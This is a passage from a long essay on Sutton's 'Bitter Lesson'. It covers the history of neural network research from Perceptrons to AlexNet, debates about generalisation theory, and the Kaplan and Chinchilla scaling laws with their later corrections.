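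Sutton has since acted on his dissent by proposing a design called OaK, for "options and knowledge". *图灵奖得主理查德·萨顿* (胡, 2026), a Chinese news report, covers his speech at the World AI Conference on 19 July 2026, where he restated the lesson and presented the design. An OaK agent picks out features of its situation and learns a skill for bringing about each one, which lets it plan in large steps instead of single movements. Sutton wants the agent, not the researcher, to decide which sub-problems to work on, and to be able to answer questions like "if I take this job, will I be happy?" He conceded that nobody can build the full design yet, and that artificial general intelligence might take another five, ten or twenty years.

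That same week, Sutton announced a company, Oak Lab, with his former student Khurram Javed. In *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, a podcast from the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital, host Sonya Huang calls "The Bitter Lesson" "the bible of the field". Sutton tells her that the field is "weird" and that language models are roughly a quarter of intelligence. He and Javed call synthetic data "a big mistake".

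Laboratories that train ever larger language models and a company founded to replace such models can both cite the same essay. Writing the essay doesn't make Sutton right about which of them it favours. His evidence against language models is mostly an analogy with earlier cases, and OaK has no results comparable to theirs. But people who cite the lesson in support of scaling language models can't claim his authority for that view.

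### The mathematics of autumn 2026

Language models then produced the strongest evidence so far for general methods. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released results on 372 open mathematical problems, out of about 4,000 that it had given its model. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that 63% were full solutions and another 27% solved special cases. Each result took an average of about three hours of the computation available to an ordinary ChatGPT Pro subscriber. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) reports that in November AI systems helped produce a machine-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for 167 years.

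On the soft reading, this confirms the lesson, since a general model did what nobody had managed with software built for each branch of mathematics. Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, goes further and treats mathematics as a preview of AI research. He quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who sees very little evidence that current systems can ask powerful questions or open new fields. Patel replies that they solved a Millennium Prize problem without that ability. He thinks that ability matters less in AI research, because laboratories mainly want methods that make training cheaper or models smarter. He writes that they don't value theory for its own sake, and that fifteen years of progress in deep learning "has not required much new theory anyway".

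That last statement is close to the experiment-first norm, but the mathematical results don't support it, because successful proofs can't show how much theory deep learning needed. The results don't settle the argument about human knowledge either. Patel attributes much of the models' success to connecting ideas from many fields, and people wrote those ideas down. Sutton had already told Patel that mathematics was different because a system can have the goal of finding a proof.

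The results could even weaken the case for putting experiment before theory. Leech and colleagues estimate very roughly that each result cost between $100 and $1,000. The small trial, which runs on eight chips for a day and a half, uses 288 chip-hours, or $720 if a chip-hour costs $2.50. If AI can produce useful theory about neural networks at a similar price, researchers will have less reason to skip it. But someone must first decide which simplified account of a network is worth proving things about, and Ord doubts the models can formulate that kind of question.

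## Neural networks as an outsider programme that won

Many deep learning researchers were ready to accept Sutton's argument because it seemed to match their own field's history. As they tell it, a few people kept working on neural networks for decades while theorists explained why the networks couldn't succeed, and then one large experiment proved the theorists wrong. Most of these events did happen, but the people who excluded neural networks were mostly rival engineers, and the neural network researchers used more theory than this account suggests.

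### From *Perceptrons* to ImageNet

In *Perceptrons* (1969), Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert of MIT analysed the simple networks that the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt had been building since the late 1950s. Geoffrey Hinton, who started graduate work in 1972, recalls in *Neural Net Worth*, published in Communications of the ACM, that the book left people thinking neural networks were nonsense, although "it didn't actually say that". Yann LeCun remembers reading a paper that Hinton had written in coded language to get around the taboo on neural networks.

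Neural networks came back into fashion in the 1980s, when Hinton and two colleagues popularised backpropagation, which uses the chain rule to work out how each parameter in a many-layered network affects the error. According to Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise*, LeCun's networks were reading cheques for banks by the mid-1990s, but they did badly on larger images. Many researchers moved to support vector machines, which had a more elegant mathematical theory. People joked that putting "neural networks" in a paper's title lowered its chances of acceptance at the Neural Information Processing Systems conference (NIPS). A computer vision researcher repeats the joke in an introduction to the AlexNet paper, reprinted in Communications of the ACM in 2017, and admits to having been a sceptic.

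Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton (2017) added a prologue to the reprint of *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*. They report there that the leading computer vision conference rejected a paper by LeCun and his collaborators on the grounds that a paper about neural networks offered "no insight into how to design a vision system".

In the 2012 ImageNet contest, programs trained on 1.2 million labelled photographs and then sorted new ones into 1,000 categories, with five guesses per picture. The AlexNet team won with a 15.3% top-5 error, the share of pictures for which all five guesses were wrong. The runner-up's was 26.2%. The team averaged the predictions of seven networks, two of which had also trained on a larger collection of images, but a single network alone had an error of 18.2%. That network had 60 million parameters, a thousand times as many as a network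 LeCun described in 1998, and trained in five or six days on two graphics cards.

Two years before Sutton's essay, the prologue drew a very similar lesson: given enough computation and data, "learning beats programming" for complicated tasks that combine many noisy cues. Hinton, LeCun and Yoshua Bengio later shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour.

### Three objections that failed

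The first objection was that perceptrons can't compute some very simple functions. A single unit with two inputs, each either 0 or 1, fires if w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ is greater than a threshold t. To fire only when exactly one input is on, w₁ and w₂ must each be greater than t, and t can't be negative, because the unit must not fire when both inputs are off. But then w₁ + w₂ is greater than 2t, and so greater than t, which means the unit wrongly fires when both inputs are on.

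Minsky and Papert proved more general results about networks in which many fixed detectors, each looking at part of an image, feed one adjustable unit. *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research* (Olazaran, 1991), a thesis based partly on interviews with the participants, explains their result on parity. Such a network can tell whether the number of lit points is odd or even only if at least one detector looks at the entire image. Rosenblatt's Mark I machine had an image of 400 points, and each of its detectors could look at no more than 40.

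These proofs are correct, but they don't apply to networks with more adjustable layers. The two-input case can be solved by adding a hidden unit that fires only when both inputs are on and then subtracts 2 from the total. But nobody in the 1960s had a good way to train such a network. Readers who took the book as a proof against neural networks in general were relying on Minsky and Papert's "intuitive judgement" that the extension to more layers was "sterile". Minsky and Papert themselves called confirming or rejecting that judgement an important research problem.

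The second objection concerned local minima. Training adjusts the parameters to reduce the loss, so it could get stuck at a point where the loss is lower than at nearby points but far above the lowest possible value. Nobody could prove that this wouldn't happen. LeCun says that bad local minima turned out to be rare, and that larger networks had less trouble with them. This is plausible on a rough argument that a point is a local minimum only if the loss rises in every direction, and a network with millions of parameters has millions of directions in which the loss could fall. But *Deep learning* (2021), a review by statisticians, still treats the idea that extra parameters make training tractable as a working hypothesis.

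Experiments showed that training usually works long before anyone could fully explain why. The former sceptic is content with this in the introduction, proposing to "leave it to the theoreticians to find an explanation while experimentalists forge ahead". This clear statement of the experiment-first norm appeared two years before "The Bitter Lesson".

The third objection was that a large network would overfit, memorising its training examples and doing badly on new ones. Classical learning theory seemed to support this. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn explain in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) that the theory measures the capacity of a whole class of models, roughly how flexibly the class can fit any set of examples. If the capacity is small compared with the amount of data, then with high probability every model in the class has nearly the same error on new cases as on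 the training examples. For neural networks, capacity grows with the number of parameters. With far more parameters than examples, the guarantee becomes so weak that it allows any error on new cases.

However, the theorem only gives the conditions needed for a guarantee, and a network that doesn't meet them may still work. Not every theorist thought that size was the problem, either. In the 1990s Peter Bartlett proved a bound, for one type of network, that depends on how large the weights are rather than how many there are.

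### Training on random labels

Zhang, Samy Bengio and colleagues (2016), including the theorists Moritz Hardt and Benjamin Recht, tested the classical explanations directly in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*. They trained a network with about 1.6 million parameters on 50,000 pictures from CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories. It labelled all of the training pictures correctly and about 86% of new ones. They then replaced every training label with a random one, so that a picture of a frog might be labelled a truck, and trained the same network again with the same settings. It again reproduced every training label, but it labelled 9.8% of new pictures correctly, about what guessing would achieve.

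Training on the random labels took only slightly longer. The network could even memorise labels for pictures of random noise. On ImageNet, a larger network learned 95.2% of more than a million random labels without retuning.

One standard measure of capacity, Rademacher complexity, asks almost exactly the question that this experiment answers. For n training examples and a class of models H, it is

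R̂(H) = E[ max over h in H of (1/n) Σ σᵢ h(xᵢ) ]

Each σᵢ is +1 or −1, chosen by coin toss, h(xᵢ) is a model's answer on example i, and E is the average over many sets of tosses. The value is near 0 if no model in the class can match the tosses, and 1 if some model can always match them perfectly. Since networks can fit random labels, Zhang and colleagues expect a value close to 1, and a bound based on that value is uninformative.

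The comparison between the two runs is even more damaging. Both used the same architecture, number of parameters and training procedure, so any explanation based only on those things has to predict the same gap between training and test performance, but the actual gaps were about 14 and 90 percentage points. Standard ways of discouraging memorisation couldn't account for the difference either, since the original network scored 89% with two of them switched on and 86% with both off.

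This refutes a family of explanations, but it doesn't show that theory can't explain generalisation. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) argues that other bounds, some of them decades old, do fit the evidence. One type depends on how briefly a trained model can be described, like the bound for several tasks that Gan and colleagues reproduce. With a single task of m examples, that bound limits the gap to

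√[(ℓ ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2m]

where ℓ is again the length of the description in bits, and δ makes almost no difference. A random choice among ten labels carries about 3.3 bits, so a network that has memorised 50,000 of them almost certainly needs a description of at least 166,000 bits. The formula then gives a gap of up to 107 percentage points, which rules out nothing. But suppose the network trained on true labels could be compressed to 10,000 bits. Then the gap would be at most 26 points. Such a bound can tell the two networks apart because it depends on what each one learned.

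The bound holds for any way of describing models that is fixed in advance, so it can't explain why training on real photographs should produce a network with a short description. Sterkenburg and colleagues make a related complaint about accounts that say training prefers "simple" models. Classical theory has a theorem connecting the simplicity of a class of models with good generalisation. They argue that the newer accounts have no such theorem for the simplicity of an individual model, and that the familiar word "simple" obscures this gap.

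The random-label experiment needed little compute and improved no benchmark score. Zhang and colleagues ran it to test an explanation, so it is a poor example of experiment opposed to theory. Recht, one of Zhang's co-authors, also co-wrote the 2017 talk that compared machine learning to alchemy.

### Who kept neural networks out?

Two of the three main American groups had given up on neural networks before *Perceptrons* appeared, according to Olazaran's interviews, which correct the usual account of the book's effect. At the Stanford Research Institute (SRI), Charles Rosen and Nils Nilsson had failed to find a way to train more than one layer. Around 1966, with their funding running out, they hired a student of Minsky's, learned the programming language LISP and began work on a mobile robot called Shakey. Bernard Widrow at Stanford took his single-layer methods into signal processing, where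 they worked well in telephone systems and antennas.

That left Rosenblatt, who struggled to raise money. A former official at the Office of Naval Research told Olazaran that the office could give sums of about $40,000 to $50,000, while ARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, could offer hundreds of thousands or even millions. Rosenblatt never got money on that scale, and he died in a boating accident in 1971.

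Minsky and Papert wanted to redirect funding, and said they were driven partly by seeing money and effort wasted on neural networks. Rosenblatt's colleague David Block replied that people can't see whether a newspaper photograph has an odd number of dots either. Papert later complained in *One AI or Many?* (1988) that the standard history had cast him in a "romantic story".

Olazaran concludes that nothing in *Perceptrons* compelled anyone to abandon the field. His sociological method makes this conclusion almost inevitable, since it assumes that evidence alone never ends a scientific dispute. His interviews are more convincing than his method, and they suggest that the engineers stopped for the ordinary reason that they were stuck on technical problems.

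Better theory might have helped early neural network researchers. In the comments on *The Perceptron Controversy*, an essay by Yuxi Liu, one contributor estimates that TD-Gammon, a successful backgammon network of the 1990s, took about 2 × 10¹³ FLOP to train. In 1962, SRI had a machine that stored its weights in magnetic cores. A machine like that, updating 10,000 weights 10,000 times a second, could have done that much arithmetic in a little over two days. A computer engineer replies that the hardware would have been too expensive and the network not very useful. These rough figures suggest that the missing algorithm and the lack of compute both held researchers back.

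Cardon, Cointet and Mazières (2018), in *Neurons spike back*, describe the main conflict as one between neural network researchers and the "symbolic" school, which built programs out of explicit rules. They collected 106,278 publications that used terms such as "perceptron" or "deep learning", and 65,522 that used terms such as "expert system" or "Prolog", and tracked the balance between the two groups in the works these publications cited. They also mapped the 100 authors most cited in papers on artificial intelligence, who fell into two separate clusters.

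This supports the view that neural networks lost to a rival programme of engineering. But neither search included "support vector machine", the method that drew many researchers away from neural networks in the 2000s. The comparison would also miss any paper that avoided the usual terms, as Hinton's coded paper did.

The reviewers who rejected LeCun's paper wanted to learn how to design a vision system, because most people in the field expected to design one by hand. They don't seem to have worried about generalisation bounds. They made the mistake Sutton describes, trusting human knowledge of the subject too much, and this had little to do with predicting how a network would train.

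In other cases, theorists more clearly stood in the way. Liu (2024), in *Notes for a talk on the history of neural networks*, recounts that Paul Werbos worked out backpropagation as a doctoral student at Harvard in the early 1970s, but his committee told him he had to prove some theorems first. When he came back with a simplified version, the committee agreed that it would work but called it too trivial for a Harvard doctorate. Werbos lost his funding and only managed to publish the method in 1982.

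Jürgen Schmidhuber, who led a neural network group in Switzerland, has complained for years that the standard history credits Hinton, LeCun and Bengio with work that other people did first. He has a point about the 2012 ImageNet result, which was impressive but built on ideas others were also pursuing. Krizhevsky and colleagues describe their two-GPU design as somewhat similar to an earlier network from Schmidhuber's group, and they cite two of that group's papers.

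### Were the empiricists right?

The vision researchers who doubted neural networks were empiricists too. One former sceptic told Hinton that only results on real-world datasets would convince the field, and until 2012 the results favoured the sceptics. Support vector machines won the ImageNet contest in 2010 and 2011, so anyone judging by those scores alone would have backed the wrong method. Hinton's group kept going because of their beliefs about how learning should work, which the scores supported only later.

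Krizhevsky and colleagues also made good use of theory. Backpropagation is applied calculus. Convolution builds in what they call "strong and mostly correct assumptions about the nature of images", and its design goes back to studies of the visual cortex in cats and monkeys. The team took overfitting seriously, and this classical worry led them to a better design even though it was too pessimistic. Naming one of 1,000 categories gives about 10 bits of information, so 1.2 million labels supply about 12 million bits, which they judged too little to determine 60 million parameters. They therefore trained on shifted and mirrored copies of the pictures and used dropout, which switches off a random half of the units in some layers at each step. Without the copies, they report, overfitting would have forced them to use a much smaller network.

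Not all of their expectations were right. They thought it would help to train the network on unlabelled pictures first, but they left this step out to keep the experiments simple and still won.

Hinton's own past provides a strong argument for trying things before arguing about them. According to Liu, he resisted backpropagation from 1982 to 1985, partly because he expected it to get stuck in local minima. He preferred Boltzmann machines, a kind of network with a neater interpretation in terms of probability, but they never worked well in practice. When he finally tried backpropagation on a small problem, he concluded that it had failed because the weights didn't look the way he expected, but then he checked the error and found it was zero, which meant the network had solved the problem.

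But people take more from this history than the advice to run easy tests. They conclude that those who ignore theoretical objections and build something big will turn out to be right. To check that, we would have to count the people who ignored objections and were wrong, and we seldom hear from them. Suppose 100 groups persist with an unfashionable idea and five succeed. All 100 will remember being rejected, so rejection doesn't help us tell which groups are right.

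Some of the failures came from the same field. Rosenblatt's last big project was Tobermory, a room-sized speech recognition machine with four layers and 12,000 magnetic-core weights. He began it in 1961 and finished in 1967, by which time an ordinary digital computer could simulate such a network faster. In the 1980s the Japanese government paid for a decade of work on its "Fifth Generation" of parallel computers, which were supposed to reach artificial intelligence by running logic programs. This project also relied confidently on more computation, but logic programming didn't gain enough from it to reach that goal.

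Hinton's advice to young researchers has the same problem. He told Communications of the ACM that if people say your intuitions are wrong, either your intuitions are bad and it doesn't matter what you do, or they are good and you should follow them. But what a researcher with bad intuitions works on matters a great deal to whoever funds the work, and to the researcher, who could be doing something else. AlexNet was an easy bet to defend because failure would have wasted only a week on two gaming cards and harmed no one. Larger bets need a better justification than that earlier researchers persisted and succeeded.

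Understanding AI draws the opposite lesson from the same events. Since conventional wisdom was wrong about neural networks, it could now be wrong about scaling, and the field may again need stubborn people who try something else. Giving up can also be the right decision. Ted Hoff, who had worked on neural networks with Widrow, left for Intel and helped create the microprocessor. Liu thinks he was right to leave, because nobody could have built much with neural networks in the 1970s, even with backpropagation.

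## Scaling laws and how they made large experiments predictable

A failed training run for AlexNet would have wasted about a week on two gaming GPUs. Training GPT-3 on 300 billion tokens took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP, and few teams could afford to train such a model twice. Scaling laws, the fitted formulas that relate loss to model size, data and compute, gave teams a reason to expect that a run of this size would be worth the cost.

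### From small models to a curve

To make a scaling law, researchers train a series of increasingly large models and record the final loss of each. They then fit a curve to the results, usually a power law, and extend it to larger models. In a power law, doubling the size of the model always multiplies the loss by the same factor. A power law is a straight line on a graph with logarithmic scales on both axes, so it is easy to extend.

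The first influential version for language models came from OpenAI. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters on up to 23 billion tokens of web text. When the models had plenty of text, the loss followed

L(N) = (N_c / N)^0.076

where N is the number of parameters and N_c is a constant. Doubling N therefore multiplies the loss by 2^−0.076, or about 0.95. Similar formulas held for data and compute. The shape of the network hardly mattered: changing the ratio of its width to its depth by a factor of 40 changed the loss by only a few percent. A researcher could easily conclude that size mattered much more than clever design, as Sutton had argued ten months earlier.

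Kaplan and colleagues also worked out how to divide a growing compute budget C between the number of parameters N and the number of training tokens D. They found that N should grow as C^0.73 and D as C^0.27, so a team with ten times the compute should train a model about 5.4 times as large on only 1.9 times as much text. This advice influenced the size of GPT-3 and several later models. DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion parameters and a model from Microsoft and Nvidia had 530 billion, but each was trained on at most about 300 billion tokens.

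### How to divide a compute budget

DeepMind then reached a different answer. For *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues trained more than 400 models with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters and analysed them in three ways. In one analysis, they fixed nine compute budgets and trained models of various sizes on each, giving the smaller models more text. At every budget, loss fell and then rose as model size increased, because the smallest models could not learn enough and the largest used up the budget before they had been trained on enough text. The team fitted a power law to the lowest points of the nine curves and extended it to Gopher's budget, about 190 times the largest of the nine.

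Another of the analyses fits one formula to all the runs:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss that even a perfect model would have, because no model can predict text exactly. The next term is the penalty for having limited parameters, and the last is the penalty for training on limited text. The published constants are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. Hoffmann and colleagues based the three terms on a standard way of dividing up error in learning theory, so the formula's form came partly from theory, although its constants came from experiments. Theoretical results for simpler cases had suggested exponents of about one half, which turned out to be too high.

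Compute-optimal training means choosing the N and D that give the lowest loss for a fixed C. Since C ≈ 6ND, a team that chooses N has also chosen D = C/(6N). Putting this into the formula gives

L = E + A N^(−α) + B (6N/C)^β

At the lowest point, the derivative with respect to N is zero:

−αA N^(−α−1) + βB (6/C)^β N^(β−1) = 0

Multiplying by N and rearranging gives

αA/N^α = βB/D^β

The left side measures how much the loss falls when the model gets 1% more parameters, and the right side how much it falls with 1% more text. If the two sides differed, the team could lower the loss by moving some compute from one to the other. Replacing D with C/(6N) and solving for N gives the best split:

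N = G (C/6)^(β/(α+β)) and D = (1/G) (C/6)^(α/(α+β)), where G = (αA/βB)^(1/(α+β))

If α and β are about equal, both N and D grow roughly as the square root of compute, so a model trained with ten times the compute should have about three times the parameters and train on about three times the text. The three analyses gave exponents for N of 0.50, 0.49 and 0.46, all far below Kaplan's 0.73.

### Gopher and Chinchilla

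Hoffmann and colleagues tested their answer by training Chinchilla, which had 70 billion parameters and read 1.4 trillion tokens. With the published constants, the predicted losses are:

- Gopher: 1.69 + 0.0521 + 0.2511 ≈ 1.993
- Chinchilla: 1.69 + 0.0835 + 0.1632 ≈ 1.937

Compared with Gopher's, Chinchilla's predicted loss is slightly higher because the model is smaller and much lower because it was trained on more data. The net difference of 0.057 means that, on a typical token, Chinchilla should give the correct answer about 6% more probability than Gopher does. DeepMind describes the two compute budgets as equal, but the standard estimate of 6ND (six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens) gives 5.04 × 10²³ FLOP for Gopher and 5.88 × 10²³ for Chinchilla. The extra compute accounts for only about a fifth of the predicted gap, since Gopher's predicted loss would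 still have been about 1.983 if it had been trained on 350 billion tokens, enough to match Chinchilla's compute.

The actual models differed as predicted. Chinchilla did better than Gopher on every part of a large collection of test text. On MMLU, a set of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, it scored 67.6% against Gopher's 60.0%. It was also a quarter of Gopher's size, so it needed much less compute to run.

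This was strong evidence for the new split, though the two models also differed in other ways. Chinchilla used a better optimiser, the algorithm that updates the parameters, and stored some numbers more precisely. In tests on a smaller model, these changes together clearly lowered the loss. DeepMind also had only these two comparable runs at large scale, and none at intermediate sizes.

### Why Kaplan's exponents were wrong

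Two papers from June 2024 explain the disagreement. In *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024) first imitated Kaplan's set-up. On one dataset, the best model size grew as C^0.835, close to the exponent of 0.88 that Kaplan and colleagues had found before a correction for batch size lowered it to 0.73. Porian and colleagues then removed the likely errors one at a time.

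Kaplan and colleagues hadn't counted the compute used by the network's last layer, which turns its output into a probability for each token. This omission leaves out about 10% of the compute for the larger models in the study but about 90% for the smallest. Counting the last layer lowered the exponent to 0.706.

The next problem was warm-up, the period at the start of training when the learning rate rises gradually from near zero. Kaplan and colleagues used 3,000 steps of warm-up for every model, or about 1.6 billion tokens. Small models had to train for longer than they otherwise needed to get past it, so small budgets seemed to require a lot of text, and the amount required seemed to grow little as budgets increased. Matching the warm-up to the size of each model lowered the exponent to 0.602. When Porian and colleagues also tuned the learning rate, the batch size and one other optimiser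 setting for each model, the exponent fell to 0.497, almost exactly DeepMind's result.

Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, attribute most of the discrepancy to another omission. Kaplan and colleagues did not count the embedding parameters, which form a table that assigns a list of numbers to each token in the vocabulary. One of their small models, with two layers of width 128, had about 390,000 counted parameters and another 6.4 million in the embedding table for its 50,257-token vocabulary. In a model with billions of parameters, the table is a small share of the total, so leaving it out distorts only the lower part of the curve.

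Pearce and Song rewrote DeepMind's formula using Kaplan's way of counting parameters and simulated models in Kaplan's range of sizes. They got exponents between 0.74 and 0.78. They also trained five tiny models and found an exponent of 0.49 when they counted all the parameters and 0.74 when they left out the embeddings.

Kaplan and colleagues left out the embeddings because the curves looked cleaner without them. But a clean curve can still be wrong. In Porian's reproduction of the original set-up, the incorrect power law had an R² of 0.999, where 1 is a perfect fit.

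Following the wrong exponents wasted compute. By the corrected formula described below, a run with the best split could have matched Gopher's loss with about half of Gopher's compute. It could have matched the 530-billion-parameter model's loss with about a third of that model's compute, if the same constants apply to its data. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) estimates that changing the split had produced a 3.7-fold gain by 2023. Each oversized model also cost more to run for as long as people used it.

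Experimentalists and theorists can both find support in this episode. Hoffmann and colleagues thought that Kaplan's main error concerned how the learning rate declined during training, but both later papers found that this had little effect. DeepMind therefore corrected the advice without knowing what had caused the error, which fits the experiment-first norm. But anyone could have found the missing parameters by multiplication, without training anything. It might have been hard to see in 2020 how much they mattered, but asking why the exponent should be 0.73 would have been far cheaper than training a series of oversized models.

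### Errors in Chinchilla's own fit

DeepMind's formula had problems too. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) tried to replicate it in *Chinchilla Scaling*. They didn't have the original data, so they recovered 240 results from the positions and colours of the dots in a published graph. The formula fitted these results badly.

Part of the trouble was that the paper rounded the fitted value of β from 0.2849 to 0.28. Since D is around 10¹¹, this small difference makes the data penalty about 13% too large. The fitting program also stopped too early, because it averaged the errors over the runs instead of adding them up, and the smaller value met its stopping condition. One of the original paper's lead authors confirmed this. The same mistake produced an implausibly narrow range of uncertainty for the exponent on N, from 0.454 to 0.455, which would have required about 600,000 training runs.

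The table applies the three sets of constants to the same formulas. The last two columns give the best use of Chinchilla's compute.

| Constants | Gopher's predicted loss | Chinchilla's predicted loss | Best number of parameters | Best number of tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues, rounded | 1.993 | 1.937 | 32 billion | 3.0 trillion |
| Hoffmann and colleagues, unrounded | 1.967 | 1.921 | 41 billion | 2.4 trillion |
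| Besiroglu and colleagues | 2.000 | 1.974 | 73 billion | 1.3 trillion |

The predicted losses barely change, but the recommended size more than doubles, because the loss curve is almost flat near its minimum and models of quite different sizes have nearly the same loss. A formula can therefore predict loss well but the best model size poorly. Besiroglu and colleagues estimated that the original fit implies about 70 tokens per parameter, while their own fit and DeepMind's other two analyses imply about 20.

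DeepMind's error did not lead it to choose a poor size for Chinchilla. Its three analyses suggested between 40 and 70 billion parameters, and it chose 70 billion, partly for practical reasons. Under the corrected constants, Chinchilla is almost exactly optimal.

Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, also found that the parameter counts in the original Chinchilla paper differ by up to 15.2% from those a standard formula gives for the same networks. The best ratio is about 20 tokens per parameter with either set of counts. When they deliberately multiplied every count by the same number, the ratio's trend with compute stayed flat, but adding a fixed number to every count bent it. Leaving out the embeddings is much closer to the second kind of error, which helps explain why Kaplan and colleagues were so far off.

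If every small model in the ladder trains on exactly 20 tokens per parameter, N and D always rise together. When α and β are similar, the two penalties then have nearly the same shape, and researchers can't tell from the data how much of the loss comes from each. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026) proves that the estimated constants are very uncertain in this case. The remedy is to include some runs with far too little text and some with far too much, even though those runs produce worse models.

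### Small models, scarce text and reinforcement learning

Many developers now deliberately train models far past the compute-optimal point. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha et al., 2025) reports that developers who want a small model now use about 2,000 tokens per parameter, a hundred times Chinchilla's ratio. They do this to save compute when the model is run after training, which takes about 2N operations per token for a model with N parameters. Processing ten trillion tokens with a 70-billion-parameter model takes 1.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, more than twice the compute used to train Chinchilla.

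Suppose a company used Chinchilla's training compute to train a model with eight billion parameters instead. The model could be trained on about 12 trillion tokens, and the corrected formula predicts a loss of 2.02, compared with 1.97 for Chinchilla. It would be slightly worse than Gopher, but running it would take about a ninth of the compute that Chinchilla needs. This prediction goes well beyond the range of the original runs, so the exact loss is unreliable, but the tradeoff is clearly attractive for a widely used product.

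The case for small models gets stronger if they can try a problem several times. A model that solves a problem 30% of the time has a 76% chance of solving it at least once in four independent attempts (1 − 0.7⁴). A model four times the size that solves it half the time gets only one attempt for the same compute. Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, added repeated attempts to the Chinchilla formula and fitted it to 106 small models. Under the new formula, the best models were much smaller and trained on much more text. They then trained some models this way, and these did better than models sized by the Chinchilla rule. But all of them had fewer than a billion parameters, and a correct attempt among several is useful only if someone can recognise it.

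Training on more text also depends on how much text exists. According to Kim and colleagues, the compute used to train language models on text grows about fourfold a year, while the supply of web text grows by only 3%. Developers can train a model on the same text several times, but the Chinchilla formula assumes that every token is new.

To study this, Kim and colleagues trained models on only 200 million tokens. With standard settings, repeating the data too many times or adding too many parameters eventually raised the loss, and a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million. They fixed this by using up to 30 times the usual weight decay, which discourages large parameter values. The loss then fell smoothly as the models grew, towards an estimated limit of 3.43. Theory about simpler models had predicted that larger models would keep improving if researchers tuned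 this kind of setting properly. Averaging the predictions of three separately trained models, each with 300 million parameters, gave a lower loss than the estimated limit for a single model of any size.

So the smooth curve depended on the training recipe and the choice of formula as well as on scale. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* that a formula should not have separate penalties for model size and data when text repeats, because the effect of each repetition depends on model size. Their formula, which links the two, fits such experiments substantially better.

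Reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and receives a reward for correct answers, needs a different curve because nobody can solve more than 100% of the problems. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, use an S-shaped one:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R(C) is the share of problems solved after compute C, R₀ is the share at the start, and A is the ceiling the method approaches. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half its possible gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. The team fitted the curve to the first 50,000 chip-hours of a run on mathematics problems and correctly predicted the results up to 100,000.

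One of their principles, which they call "Embracing the Bitter Lesson", is that researchers should compare fitted curves rather than current scores, because a method that leads at small scale can fall behind at large scale. This version of the slogan is more useful than asking whether an idea is "pilled", because researchers know what to measure and can find out that they were wrong.

These predictions extend much less far than Chinchilla's did. Khatri and colleagues only doubled the compute, and *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) nearly doubled it. It compared an S-shaped curve with one that rises steadily with the logarithm of compute. Both fit the early results about equally well, but the steady curve increasingly overestimated later scores. Predictions were reliable for mathematics, the subject of the training, but more fragile for coding and planning. Outside language models, *An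 Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) reports reliable predictions across a hundredfold increase in compute, but only after replacing the raw reward, which did not rise smoothly, with a rating like those used in chess.

### A budget without a mechanism

A team with a good scaling law can estimate the loss of a large run before starting it. With the corrected constants, a team with ten times Chinchilla's compute should train a model of about 240 billion parameters on about 4.1 trillion tokens, and the loss should fall from 1.97 to about 1.92. A manager can compare that gain with the price before ordering any chips. If the loss during training rises above the predicted curve, the engineers know to look for a fault.

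Scaling laws made the experiment-first norm much easier to defend, because the gain from training a larger model became fairly predictable. No comparable formula predicts what six months of theoretical work will produce. Yet a team that uses a scaling law makes a quantitative prediction before starting the large run, so it does more prior analysis than the slogan "train a larger model" suggests.

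Fitting a power law, like fitting any regularity, doesn't explain it, and researchers disagree about where these power laws come from. One family of explanations says they come from the data, because some facts and patterns are common, many are rare, and a model learns the common ones first. In that case, different data should change the exponents. *Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) instead proposes that general mechanisms fix the exponents, so that different data or architectures change only the other constants, such as A and B. The disagreement matters in practice because a better exponent becomes more valuable as compute grows.

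In *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) measure how quickly the relationship between two tokens weakens with distance, and how much easier the next token becomes to predict with more preceding text. From these two measurements alone, they calculate how fast the loss should fall with more data, and the result closely matches real training runs on two datasets. The prediction is mechanistic, since they don't fit it to the loss curve. However, it covers only the exponent for data, and the datasets were children's stories and Wikipedia articles, a much narrower range of text than a large model's training data.

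The other limitation is that a scaling law for loss predicts an average over all tokens, so forecasting a particular ability takes a further step. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) found that models with a lower loss before reinforcement learning consistently did better after it. But Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, note that benchmark scores can be only weakly linked to loss.

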